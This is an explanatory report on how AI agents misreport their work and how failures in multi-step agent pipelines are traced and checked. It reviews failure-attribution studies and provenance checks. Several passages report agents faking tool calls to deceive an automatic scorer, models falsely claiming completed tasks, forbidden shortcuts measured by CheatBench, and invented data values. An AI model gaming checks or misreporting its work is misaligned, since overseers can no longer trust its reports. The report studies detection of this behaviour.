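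There is some direct evidence that agents can tamper with records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking test. Some of the agents expected an automatic scorer to inspect their trajectories and tried out ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A hacking test does not show how often agents would do the same in office work.

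### What the laboratories report

In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its programming agent Codex would sometimes falsely claim to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, Nolan reports. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims by training it on infeasible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. On OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The training may have helped on infeasible tasks, which OverclaimBench does not include, but any effect did not extend to long file reviews.

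OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some flags may be for false reports of success, which OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 listed among misaligned behaviours, but the total does not show how many. OpenAI cautions that a model may recognize when it is being tested, and that an absence of observed failures does not make the model reliable in every setting.

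Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 include a score for "false completion claims". Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, and when testing the model it found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, read Anthropic's card for that model as showing that it was markedly more honest than Opus 4.7, especially in agent work.

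The Center for AI Safety designed CheatBench to measure how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest score, 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Grok had 78%. But taking a shortcut, such as looking up a hidden answer, is different from giving a false account of the work. An agent that took no shortcuts could still read 150 of 200 reports and claim to have read them all.

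OverclaimBench measures that kind of claim directly, but Smyth and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

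## How the step that caused a failure is found

Suppose someone compares the inspection report with the paper originals and finds that the report's average for 2024 is far too low. The run took about 240 steps, and nearly all of them look correct. Checking the saved files can narrow the search to one stage, but extraction alone took 200 steps. The remaining task is to use the failed run's trajectory to find the root step, which is the earliest step whose mistake led to the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution.

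### Three different targets

Different studies of failure attribution look for different steps. Suppose the agent leaves a subfolder out of the file list at step 3, notices at step 6 that the count is short, and adds the missing reports. At step 31, it gets an empty page for the first scan and decides to enter typical values for every report it cannot read. At step 238, the writing agent states the wrong trend.

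| Target | Step in this example |
|---|---|
| The earliest error | 3 |
| The step whose correction would have saved the run | 31 |
| The step where the failure becomes visible | 238 |

Only step 31 tells the user what to fix. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the usual definition of this target, the decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τᵢ be the run that would result from correcting step i and letting the agent continue. The decisive step is

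i* = min{ i : Z(τᵢ) = 0 }

Some failures have no single step whose correction would prevent them. If the agent had made up each of the twelve rows separately, without first deciding on a rule, correcting one row would leave eleven made-up rows, and the report would still be wrong.

Researchers also disagree about whether to choose the earliest candidate. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead look for the error whose later effects best explain the bad result. They argue that the field's standard corpus, Who&When, typically marks the first potential mistake, which a capable agent might have repaired. That may be true of some runs, but the labels do not always mark the first error. A language model that annotated 88 Who&When runs for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* placed the original fault before the labelled step in 37 of them.

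### The Who&When corpus

Who&When, a dataset published in 2025 by a team led by Shaokun Zhang, contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for general assistants. The 58 "hand-crafted" runs come from Magentic-One, a system whose orchestrator directs other agents to browse the web, read files, write code and use a terminal. In the 126 "algorithm-generated" runs, a manager agent assembled a team of expert agents for each question. Human annotators identified the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in every run. The median length is about 33 steps for the hand-crafted runs and 10 for the others.

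*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods, introduced with the corpus, for using a language model as the judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge receives the question and the whole trajectory, then names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, the judge sees the trajectory grow one step at a time and stops once it decides that the decisive error has occurred.

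The all-at-once judge may overlook one bad step in a long text. The step-by-step judge has less to read at first, but it has to decide before it reaches any later step where the agent might repair the mistake. In the example above, it might stop at step 3.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early methods often located fewer than 10% of the decisive steps. Picking a step at random would be right about 3% of the time in a run of 33 steps and 10% of the time in a run of 10.

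### Locating hallucinations in short runs

In AgentHallu, Liu and colleagues applied the same definition to 443 runs with a hallucinated answer, mixed with 250 runs without one. The runs averaged only 7.6 steps. The table shows how often some of the judges found the right step for each type of hallucination, using the all-at-once method.

| Judge | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | Wrong information from the user | Tool use | All types |
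|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4% | 45.1% | 64.4% | 50.7% | 14.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9% | 42.7% | 54.2% | 43.8% | 15.5% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.9% | 28.1% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 3.9% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% | 30.5% | 44.9% | 43.8% | 19.4% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.3% | 26.8% | 57.6% | 39.7% | 4.9% | 32.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.9% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 7.8% | 19.0% |
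| Random choice | 9.6% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 8.7% |

The eight open models averaged 10.9%, barely better than chance. Tool use was the hardest type even for the five proprietary models, which averaged 11.6%, and both GPT-5 models did worse than a random choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge has to work out the state of the environment after each call, which is harder than checking a statement. This category also includes missing calls, where there is no faulty action to identify. This weakness matters for file pipelines, in which an agent may log a duplicate check that it never ran.

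The step-by-step method raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 19.0% to 35.9%. With GPT-5, it used more than three times as many tokens and did not improve the model's ability to tell whether a run contained a hallucination at all.

Three models' average accuracy in finding the step that caused the failure fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of eleven or more. But these runs are harder than a random sample, because Liu and colleagues discarded any on which four judge models fully agreed. Human annotators also found the task difficult, initially agreeing on the step in 77.9% of cases.

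### First mistakes in long runs

The TRAVERSE study by Rahman and colleagues, which is also the source of the transition rates in the two-state chain, covers longer runs. The researchers collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 of terminal tasks, 565 of software repair and 102 of data analysis in biology. Two annotators independently looked for the earliest error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for whether there was an error and 0.73 for its location.

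The annotators counted a step as a mistake if it changed the state of the work, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and took the task off any path to a solution. The agent could still recover in a later step. The table sorts the runs by outcome, and two of its counts are calculated from the paper's totals.

| | First mistake found | No single first mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
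| Task solved | 343 | 808 | 1,151 |
| Task failed | 779 | 588 | 1,367 |
| Total | 1,122 | 1,396 | 2,518 |

Agents that made an identifiable first mistake still solved the task in 343 of 1,122 runs (about 31%). In 43% of the failed runs, the annotators found no single turning point, so a method that always names one step would give a misleading answer for those runs.

After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing test can expose a mistake that the agent's reasoning missed. Within each type of task, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that did not. The researchers regard these comparisons as preliminary. If they hold up, the inspection job is more like the terminal tasks, because no test fails when an agent invents a defect count.

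The most common mistakes were often consequences of earlier ones. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. Someone who looks for the most obvious errors in a trajectory will therefore tend to find symptoms. (A language model assigned these types, although people had located the mistakes.)

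Rahman and colleagues then tested six judges on a benchmark of 1,423 of the runs. Each judge received the whole trajectory and had to name the first mistake or answer that there was none. These are the results for the failed runs:

| Judge | Software: exact step | Software: within 3 steps | Terminal: exact step | Terminal: within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
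| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

The best scores were 26.8% for software and 32.3% for terminal tasks. GPT-5.5 reached 63.2% on the science tasks, but those runs were much shorter and only 38 of them had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on software largely because it found no mistake in about two-thirds of the failed runs.

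Finding the approximate step can still be useful. The failed software runs averaged 28 steps, so a person who starts within three steps of the mistake has much less to read. But the best judges got within three steps in only about half the runs.

The study also concludes that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake. Its measure of detection is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged runs that had failed) and recall R (the share of failed runs that the judge flagged):

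F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best F1 was 88.2% on terminal tasks and 69.9% on software tasks. A judge that flagged every run as failed without reading it would score about 86% on terminal tasks, where three-quarters of the runs had failed, and 68% on software tasks, where about half had. Two of the six judges scored below this baseline on terminal tasks, and only GPT-5.5 scored above it on software tasks. Even the best scores were only slightly above the baseline, so they do not show that the judges could reliably tell a good run from a bad one on these two sets of tasks.

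### Training a small model to find mistakes

Large general models did poorly at this task, so Rahman and colleagues trained a small model for it, called Scout. Scout has 4 billion parameters and was trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking. It reads a trajectory, reasons about each step and labels it correct or wrong.

The training data had human labels but no explanations, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it write an analysis of every step. They kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched all the labels. Scout first learned to reproduce the analyses of 1,904 runs.

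In the second phase, reinforcement learning, Scout wrote four analyses of each run. A program scored them against the human labels, and training made Scout more likely to produce those that scored above average. The choice of score matters because only about one step in eleven is wrong. A score that required every label to be right would almost always be zero, leaving Scout with little to learn from.

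A more forgiving score could average two recalls. Let R꜀ be the share of correct steps that Scout labels correct, and Rᵢ the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong. Suppose a failed run has 30 steps, three of them wrong:

| What Scout does | R꜀ | Rᵢ | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every step correct | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Labels every step wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Catches one mistake and wrongly flags nine steps | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
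| Catches two mistakes and wrongly flags three steps | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, Scout's early, inaccurate attempts to find mistakes score no higher than labelling every step as correct, so it could learn to do only that. The product is zero unless Scout recognizes at least some of the correct steps and some of the mistaken ones.

The product has a weakness of its own. If all four analyses miss every mistake, they all score zero and Scout cannot learn which was better. The full reward therefore includes a smaller part for the verdict on the whole run:

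r = 0.7 × R꜀Rᵢ + 0.3 × V

V is 1 if Scout correctly says whether the run contains a mistake, and 0 otherwise. For a run with no mistakes, the product is replaced by 1 if Scout labels every step as correct, and by 0 otherwise.

Rahman and colleagues write that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large models, including in science tasks that were not in its training data, but their text gives no accuracy figures for this. The published figures are for a different use, choosing among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, choosing Scout's highest-rated attempt gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each achieved 81.8% with a single attempt.

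The gain was smaller on other benchmarks. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the rate with Scout was 78.0%, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.8% for a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the science benchmark BixBench, the rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which may explain the smaller gains.

Choosing well among attempts requires judging whole runs accurately, so these results are only indirect evidence that Scout can find a particular step. The method also needs at least one good attempt. If the extraction agent invents values for the scans every time, there is no good table to choose.

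### Following the dependencies

A trajectory lists steps in the order they happened, but errors pass from a step that produces information to the steps that use it. Several methods therefore turn the trajectory into a graph, with an arrow from each step to the steps that used its output.

In the inspection job, someone who knows that the 2024 average is wrong could follow the arrows back from the sentence in the report to the analysis file, the cleaned table and the 30 rows for 2024. Those rows lead to 30 of the 200 extraction steps, and in twelve of those steps the PDF reader returned nothing that supports the value. Part of this graph is easy to build for a file pipeline because each stage has specified input and output files. Connecting a value to one extraction step still requires the trajectory or a provenance record.

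Liao and colleagues automate a similar search for teams of agents:

1. A model finds the step where the failure becomes visible, usually the final answer.
2. It divides the trajectory into subtasks and draws the arrows between steps.
3. The method follows the arrows backward, which removes steps that did not contribute to the answer.
4. The model goes through the remaining steps in order and notes where an error enters, passes on, changes or gets corrected.
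5. It selects at most two candidates from this graph and two from any loops in which the agents kept repeating themselves.
6. It judges which candidate's repair would have prevented the failure.

Wang and colleagues check whole subtasks before individual steps. For each subtask, a model writes down the goal, the necessary inputs, the important evidence and the conditions for success. The method then works backward through the subtasks and examines only those that fall short. A step that received sound inputs but produced a bad output is a candidate for the root cause. If its inputs were bad, the search moves to earlier steps. The method also excludes errors that the agents later corrected.

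On Who&When, this approach found the right step in 29.3% of the hand-crafted runs and 52.0% of the algorithm-generated ones. Finding the right agent was much easier, and it did so in about 77% of the runs in each set. A stage in a file pipeline is roughly comparable to an agent, and knowing which stage caused the failure may be enough to start a repair.

Liao and colleagues report improvements of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over the previous best step scores on the two parts of the corpus. The hand-crafted part has only 58 runs, so the 3.45-point improvement amounts to two runs. Bi and colleagues, who also use a graph, report scores between 22.4% and 34.5% on the hand-crafted runs. These methods do better than the early ones, but the corpus is too small to rank them with much confidence.

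### Changing a step and running again

Under the definition of a decisive error, a candidate step can be tested directly by correcting it, letting the agent continue, and seeing whether the agent succeeds. Xia and colleagues point out that the result can be unstable. Changing one step also changes the later prompts, the tool results and how the agents coordinate, so two reruns may lead to different conclusions.

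A single successful rerun is also weak evidence because an agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody corrects anything. A fairer test would rerun the task several times from the same point, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates. If the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs with the correction and in four of ten without it, the step probably contributed to the failure. Repeating long runs is expensive, and some actions, such as sending an email, are not safe to repeat.

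Many methods therefore have a model predict how the corrected run would go. Liao and colleagues do this for their final candidates, and note that the human experts who labelled Who&When also relied on judgment rather than reruns. A high score on Who&When means that a method agrees with those experts, but does not prove that correcting the chosen steps would have made the runs succeed.

### Where tracing breaks down

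*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a simpler graph method on three business workflows: customer service, data analysis and document processing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3 70B ran each workflow in an average of four to six steps, and GPT-4o scored every step from 1 to 5.

The rule for finding the root of a failure checks the steps in order. A step is a root if it scores below a threshold and none of the steps that supplied its input did. If any of those earlier steps also scored below the threshold, the rule attributes the failure to the one with the lowest score.

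On 150 runs annotated by experts, this method found the correct root 72% of the time, compared with 38% for the same judge with the same scoring instructions but no graph. The method came fairly close to human experts, who agreed with one another in 81% of cases. The graph matters because 63% of the failing steps had inherited their error from earlier steps.

The runs were short, however, and accuracy was lowest (64%) for document processing, the workflow most like the inspection job. Accuracy fell to between 52% and 61% on runs from outside benchmarks.

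Guo, Wu and Yiu also replaced the output of the supposed root step with a correct one in 30 failed runs and had the judge score the later steps again. The scores improved in 26 of the runs. This supports the method, but some of the improvement may come from the judge giving higher scores when the input looks better.

Their analysis of the wrong attributions identifies three patterns:

- **Faults that meet (41%).** Suppose the cleaning script swaps days and months in some dates, and a separate list assigns several sites to the wrong region. Both faults affect the average for a region in a given month. The rule follows only the lower-scoring input, so it names one fault and misses the other.
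- **Long chains (33%).** The root lies at least three steps upstream, and the search stops too soon.
- **Borderline scores (26%).** The root scores just above the threshold, so the rule accepts it and blames a later step. An invented row could easily cause this if the judge sees a plausible number but not the empty output behind it.

Faults that meet are a problem for any method that must name a single step as the cause, and the second faults in the 95-run annotation study suggest that they are not rare.

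A version of the rule that considered every earlier step raised accuracy from 72% to 75%, but it also raised false attributions from 6% to 14%. Engineers who tried the system preferred the original rule, because a wrong lead several steps away wasted more of their time. Of the original rule's wrong answers, 72% were one link from the true root.

In a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, the median time to find a cause went from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. The first figure comes from a survey and the second from system logs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

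### Crashes behind the labels

All these methods assume that a step by one of the agents caused the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a text scan of the Who&When trajectories that casts doubt on this for 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, in which a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of these 25, the corpus lists an agent other than the orchestrator as responsible for the failure.

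Those labels may be right, because an agent's earlier mistake could have led the team to the page that triggered the filter, or kept the run going until it did. But under the corpus's definition, correcting the labelled step should have made the run succeed, and that is hard to know when a crash ended it. Methods are scored against the labels, so one that identifies the crash as the cause gets no credit.

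This makes scores on the hand-crafted runs hard to interpret. The 29.3% that Wang and colleagues report is 17 correct answers out of 58. Depending on how many of the 17 were in crashed runs, accuracy on the 32 runs that didn't crash could be anything from 0% to 53%. An improvement of two runs is also small compared with the 26 doubtful ones. Scoring those 32 runs separately would allow a fairer comparison.

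The same thing could happen in a file pipeline if a harness writes a default file after a crash. The trajectory might then contain no agent step that produced the file, so it makes sense to check the harness's error log before attributing the failure to the agent.

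## What a check on an intermediate file can catch

Checking the files saved after each stage can show which stage went wrong, provided that the check can detect the fault.

### Searching by halves

Suppose a pipeline has 16 stages and its final file is wrong. Checking the saved files in order could take 15 checks. If a fault stays visible in every later file, starting in the middle is faster. If the file from stage 8 is bad, the fault entered in stages 1 to 8. Otherwise, it entered in stages 9 to 16. Each check halves the number of possible stages, so four checks are enough. For n stages, log₂ n checks, rounded up, are enough.

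If the fault is in stage 11, the search goes like this:

| File checked | Result | Stages still possible |
|---|---|---|
| After stage 8 | Good | 9 to 16 |
| After stage 12 | Bad | 9 to 12 |
| After stage 10 | Good | 11 and 12 |
| After stage 11 | Bad | 11 |

Programmers use the same method to find the change that broke a program, and Git's command for it is `git bisect`. The five stages of the inspection job need at most three checks against the PDFs. The first finds unsupported rows in the cleaned table, the second finds nothing wrong with the file list, and the third finds unsupported rows in the extracted table, so the fault is in extraction.

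The method fails if a later stage hides the fault. Suppose stage 5 leaves twelve blanks in a table, stage 7 fills them with the average, and the check looks for blanks. The files from stages 8, 12, 14 and 15 all pass, so the search wrongly identifies stage 16 as the source. Running the check on the final file first guards against this. If that file passes even though its contents are wrong, the check can't be used for the search.

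A single search also finds only one fault. If stages 3 and 11 both introduce errors that the check detects, every file from stage 3 onward is bad and the search stops at stage 3. Someone who repairs that stage and reruns the rest will need a second search to find the fault in stage 11.

Another risk is that a single wrong verdict sends the search into the wrong half. If a language model does the checking and is right 90% of the time, four independent verdicts will all be right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

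### Six kinds of check

The table ranks six checks roughly by how thoroughly they can test whether a file is correct, with hypothetical errors from the inspection job as examples. The last column shows the result each check would give on the extracted table with its twelve invented rows.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it passes | The twelve rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file exists and is new | The script stopped before saving, so the table is last week's | A new table full of wrong values | Pass |
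| The format is valid | A defect count of "several" | An invented count of 3 | Pass |
| The counts reconcile | 190 rows for 200 PDFs | One report left out and another entered twice | Pass |
| Each value has a provenance record | A count with no PDF or step beside it | A record that names the right PDF for a count that is not in it | Pass, if the agent fills in the records |
| Each value matches the source | A count of 12 where the report has 21 | Last year's count, copied correctly from the same report | Fail |
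| The stage gives the same result when rerun | A total that the agent typed in without calculating it | Days and months that the script swaps every time | Pass, if the agent invents the same values again |

A file can fail an early check and pass a later one, so the ranking does not make the early checks redundant. They also take very little compute. *TAG* (Melamed, Zukerman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that runs its programmed tests first and asks a language model to judge the output only if those tests pass. The first failure ends the round, and the agent receives a specific error message, such as one that names a nonexistent column and lists the existing ones.

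To measure how much the tests helped, the team ran one stage of the system on 50 tasks, removing one component at a time. With the full system, 80% of the outputs passed all five tests. The figure was 68% without the model judges, 64% without any tests during generation, and 58% when the tests remained but the agent could not retry. The agent presumably submits its first attempt in both of the last two conditions, so the three-task difference between them gives some idea of the noise. The tests that guided the agent also scored the results, which probably inflates the full system's score.

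Format checks are useful mainly for ensuring that the next program can read the file. The legal extraction system in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) tests whether the model's output is well-formed XML, then whether it follows a schema, and sends the judgment back to the model until the output passes both tests. In the inspection job, repeating a stage this way could lead an honest agent to invent a number if the schema did not allow "unreadable" as a value.

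Reconciling counts goes further than checking the format because it compares figures that should agree. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives the example of an invoice, where the items should add up to the subtotal and the invoice date should come before the due date. This works well when the figures come from a document whose parts must agree, but less well when they are invented, because an agent that makes up a whole row can easily make it consistent.

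A rerun tests whether the stage produces the result in the file. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of checking for research that agents can read and repeat. A program checks the structure in seconds, a model spends minutes judging whether the evidence supports the claims, and another agent spends hours or days repeating the main experiments on a small scale. This last agent does not receive the reported numbers, so it cannot copy them. That precaution seems sensible, because when the team had agents reproduce 15 published papers, each from two kinds of source material, a judge found fabricated results in three of the 30 runs.

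A script should give exactly the same result each time, but a stage that relies on a language model may not, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. In one experiment, as many as 4 of 120 answers changed between correct and incorrect across identical runs. A small difference between two runs of such a stage is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

### A quotation for every value

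The faulty table passes the row-count check because it has 200 rows and the file list has 200 entries. A stricter check would require the agent to save, next to each defect count, the words in the report that state it, such as "Total defects observed: 5". A short program would then search for those words in the text that the PDF reader returned. This would expose the invented rows for the twelve scans, because the reader returned no text for them and any quotation the agent wrote would fail the search.

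The program has to read the PDFs itself or use a copy of the text that the harness saved, because an agent could invent the source text as well as the quotation.

*Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) describes a check of this kind on data from satellite test records. Every value must come with a word-for-word quotation, and a program that uses no language model deletes the value unless the quotation is in the records and agrees with it. This turned the remaining plausible errors into missing values, which a later check can detect. In the inspection job, the table would then have 200 rows but only 188 defect counts, and counting the filled cells would reveal the gap.

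The check also deleted some correct values because their quotations were incomplete. The share of true values the system kept fell to 91.5% with Qwen-plus and 89.3% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Models differ widely in how often they quote a source exactly. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of veterinary answers with citations, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched the source exactly, compared with 42% of Mistral Small 4's. Most of the inexact quotations differed only in formatting or were faithful paraphrases. If those rates held for the 188 readable reports, an exact search would flag about 13 good rows with Gemini and 109 with Mistral, plus the twelve invented rows. A person could easily check 25 rows, but 121 would be more than half the table. Sending flagged rows to a person, or asking the agent for a better quotation, would lose less data than deleting them.

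Some false alarms come from the software. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that a search for the quotations in 5.4 million rows about plants and animals found 90.12% of the quotations word for word. The search missed some of the others because the database stored quotation marks differently from the quoted text.

A more tolerant search accepts near matches. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) uses a similarity score from 0 to 100 and flags anything below a threshold. The program flagged 1.44% of the extracted facts at a threshold of 80 and 0.63% at 70. These rates exclude text about tables and figures, which caused far more failures. The inspection reports in the example may well give their defect counts in tables, so they could have the same problem.

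The opposite risk is accepting a bad match. The financial system in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) searches for the number alone if it cannot find the whole quotation. That may be safe for a figure like 615 million, but almost any inspection report contains a 3, even if only as a page number, so a search for 3 could match text unrelated to the quotation.

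### When the quotation is real but the value is wrong

An exact quotation shows only that the words are in the source. In the satellite records, a model gave an acceleration of 65 g as the limit at which a test should be aborted. The value passed the basic check because the quoted sentence contained "65 g", but a second rule removed it because the sentence didn't mention aborting. The financial system has a similar second check, because a model can attach a real number to a made-up measure.

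The inspection job would need rules like these too. A report might list five defects found this year and nine found last year. An agent that enters nine as this year's count can still support it with an accurate quotation from the report. The program could require the quotation to include the year, but someone has to think of that rule in advance.

A detailed provenance record has the same limitation. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed a record that links each claim to the exact words in the source, the version of the source, and the sequence of actions that produced the claim. It includes digital fingerprints of the text, so any later change shows up. They damaged 16 valid records in nine ways each, for instance by altering the quotation or reordering the events, and their verifier rejected all 144 damaged records. They also wrote 16 claims that shared words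 with the source but that the source did not support, and the verifier accepted all of them.

The check accepted unsupported claims because it required only that at least half of a claim's words appear in the quoted passage. By that rule, the claim "inspectors found nine defects" would pass when the passage said "inspectors found five defects". On a set of 20 examples, this word test accepted 8 of 11 unsupported claims, while a version that also compared numbers and names and looked for contradictions accepted none. On a set of 384 examples, the improved version still accepted about 7% of the unsupported claims.

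Linking the parts of the record did help detect misplaced claims. When Hu and colleagues moved a claim from one record to another, a system with linked records detected 99% of the swaps, compared with 18% for a system with separate citations and action logs. Linking could matter in the inspection job if a sorting mistake put one site's quotation beside another site's count.

A person can also compare a sample of rows with the PDFs, but a small sample is not very reliable. Ten PDFs chosen at random would include none of the twelve scans about 53% of the time, compared with about 3% for a sample of fifty.

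### What changes when a later stage has the source

A stage can check a value against its source only if it has the source, and in many pipelines the later stages don't. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested how much this matters. They use "re-derivability" to mean how much of its required information a stage can rebuild from the original problem.

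The September 2026 experiment used 120 arithmetic word problems and four small open models with their reasoning modes switched off. A four-stage pipeline extracted the facts from a problem, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. Each stage received only the previous stage's message. The researchers then planted a false intermediate step and a wrong answer in the first stage's output, and varied how many of the three later stages could also read the original problem.

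They also tried adding an inspector, an extra agent that reviews the work. A grounded inspector could read the original problem, while a blind one could not. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline without a fault | 56.7% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 20.0% |
| With the fault | 20.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 13.3% |
| With the fault, later stages have the problem | 60.0% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
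| With the fault and a blind inspector | 20.8% | 20.0% | 17.5% | 5.8% |
| With the fault and a grounded inspector | 81.7% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 41.7% |
| One direct call, no pipeline | 83.3% | 81.7% | 77.5% | 51.7% |

Access to the problem raised accuracy by 23.3 to 39.2 percentage points. Most of the gain came from giving the problem to the stage immediately after the fault. With Qwen3-14B, this change alone raised accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3% and added about 60 tokens per problem to a pipeline that used about 918.

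When the researchers replaced the words of the problem with blanks, accuracy fell to about its level without the problem, and it rose again as they restored more of the words, so the longer prompt does not explain the gain. Passing on all the earlier stages' messages did not have the same effect as passing on the problem, because those messages contained the fault. For a file pipeline, this suggests that the writing agent needs the PDFs even if it has every intermediate file.

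The grounded inspector beat the blind one by 35.8 to 60.8 points. On the two Qwen models, the blind inspector never changed whether an answer was right or wrong. When nothing was wrong with the pipeline, adding a blind inspector lowered accuracy by 19.2 points with Phi-4 and 13.3 points with Llama.

The grounded inspector's scores are close to those of a single direct call, which suggests that it mostly solved the problem again instead of finding the mistake. That is practical for a short arithmetic problem, but for the inspection job it would mean extracting the data from 200 PDFs a second time. Comparing quotations by program would take much less work.

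Having the original problem does not always cancel the effect of a faulty message. Phi-4 scored 58.3% when all three later stages had both the problem and the faulty message, and 79.2% when an uninformative line replaced the message. The Qwen models showed no clear difference. In another task, which involved finding a position on a grid, the fault reduced accuracy almost to zero, and adding the original problem restored little of it. Qwen3-14B, for example, rose from 2.5% to 22.5%.

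The experiment also suggests that the size of the damage is an unreliable guide to which stage is faulty. With Qwen3-14B, planting the same fault in the first, second, third or fourth stage left accuracy at 20.8%, 20.0%, 32.5% and 1.7%, respectively.

Bu and colleagues passed short messages rather than files between stages, and everything a stage needed was in one short problem with a known answer. They used one kind of fault for the main results. Llama did so badly even without the fault that its results are of little use for judging recovery. They also told each stage that it did not have the original problem, even when they had supplied it. They wrote their analysis plan after they had the main accuracy figures, and they describe the inspector comparison as exploratory.

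A later stage with access to the PDFs could discover that nothing supports the counts for the twelve scans, but it couldn't correct them without the paper originals.

### Whether stages are worth having

Even with no fault (the last row of the table), one direct call scored 12.5 to 31.7 points higher than the four-stage pipeline on three of the four models. Phi-4 did slightly better with the pipeline, but the difference could be chance.

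Part of the loss came from how the work was divided into four stages. When Bu and colleagues used three stages instead (understand, solve, answer), the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a single call on all four models. Giving every later stage the original problem had a similar effect, except with Llama. The four-stage design seems to have lost information between stages, which is a reason to use fewer stages and to give the later ones the source. The loss is not evidence that dividing work into stages is always harmful.

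The case for using stages is strongest when a single call is impractical. The 188 readable reports in the example total 940,000 tokens, whereas an arithmetic problem takes a few lines. Each stage can work with a short, focused context, which is one of the intended benefits of the Interpretable Context Methodology. Melamed and colleagues add that each stage can have its own tools and tests, and that a failure in one stage does not ruin the work already done.

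Their system writes rules that detect suspicious activity in computer networks. In production, it started with 931 ideas for rules and produced 331 finished rules. The first stage, which writes a database query, rejected 52.5% of the ideas, and each later stage passed at least 87% of what it received. An agent that decides a task is impossible can give up and state the reason. This option would suit the twelve scans.

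These figures show the tests in use, but they include no comparison with a single agent that had the same tools and tests. The arithmetic experiment included that kind of comparison, but its problems were too small to need a pipeline. Nobody appears to have compared the two designs on a long document job.

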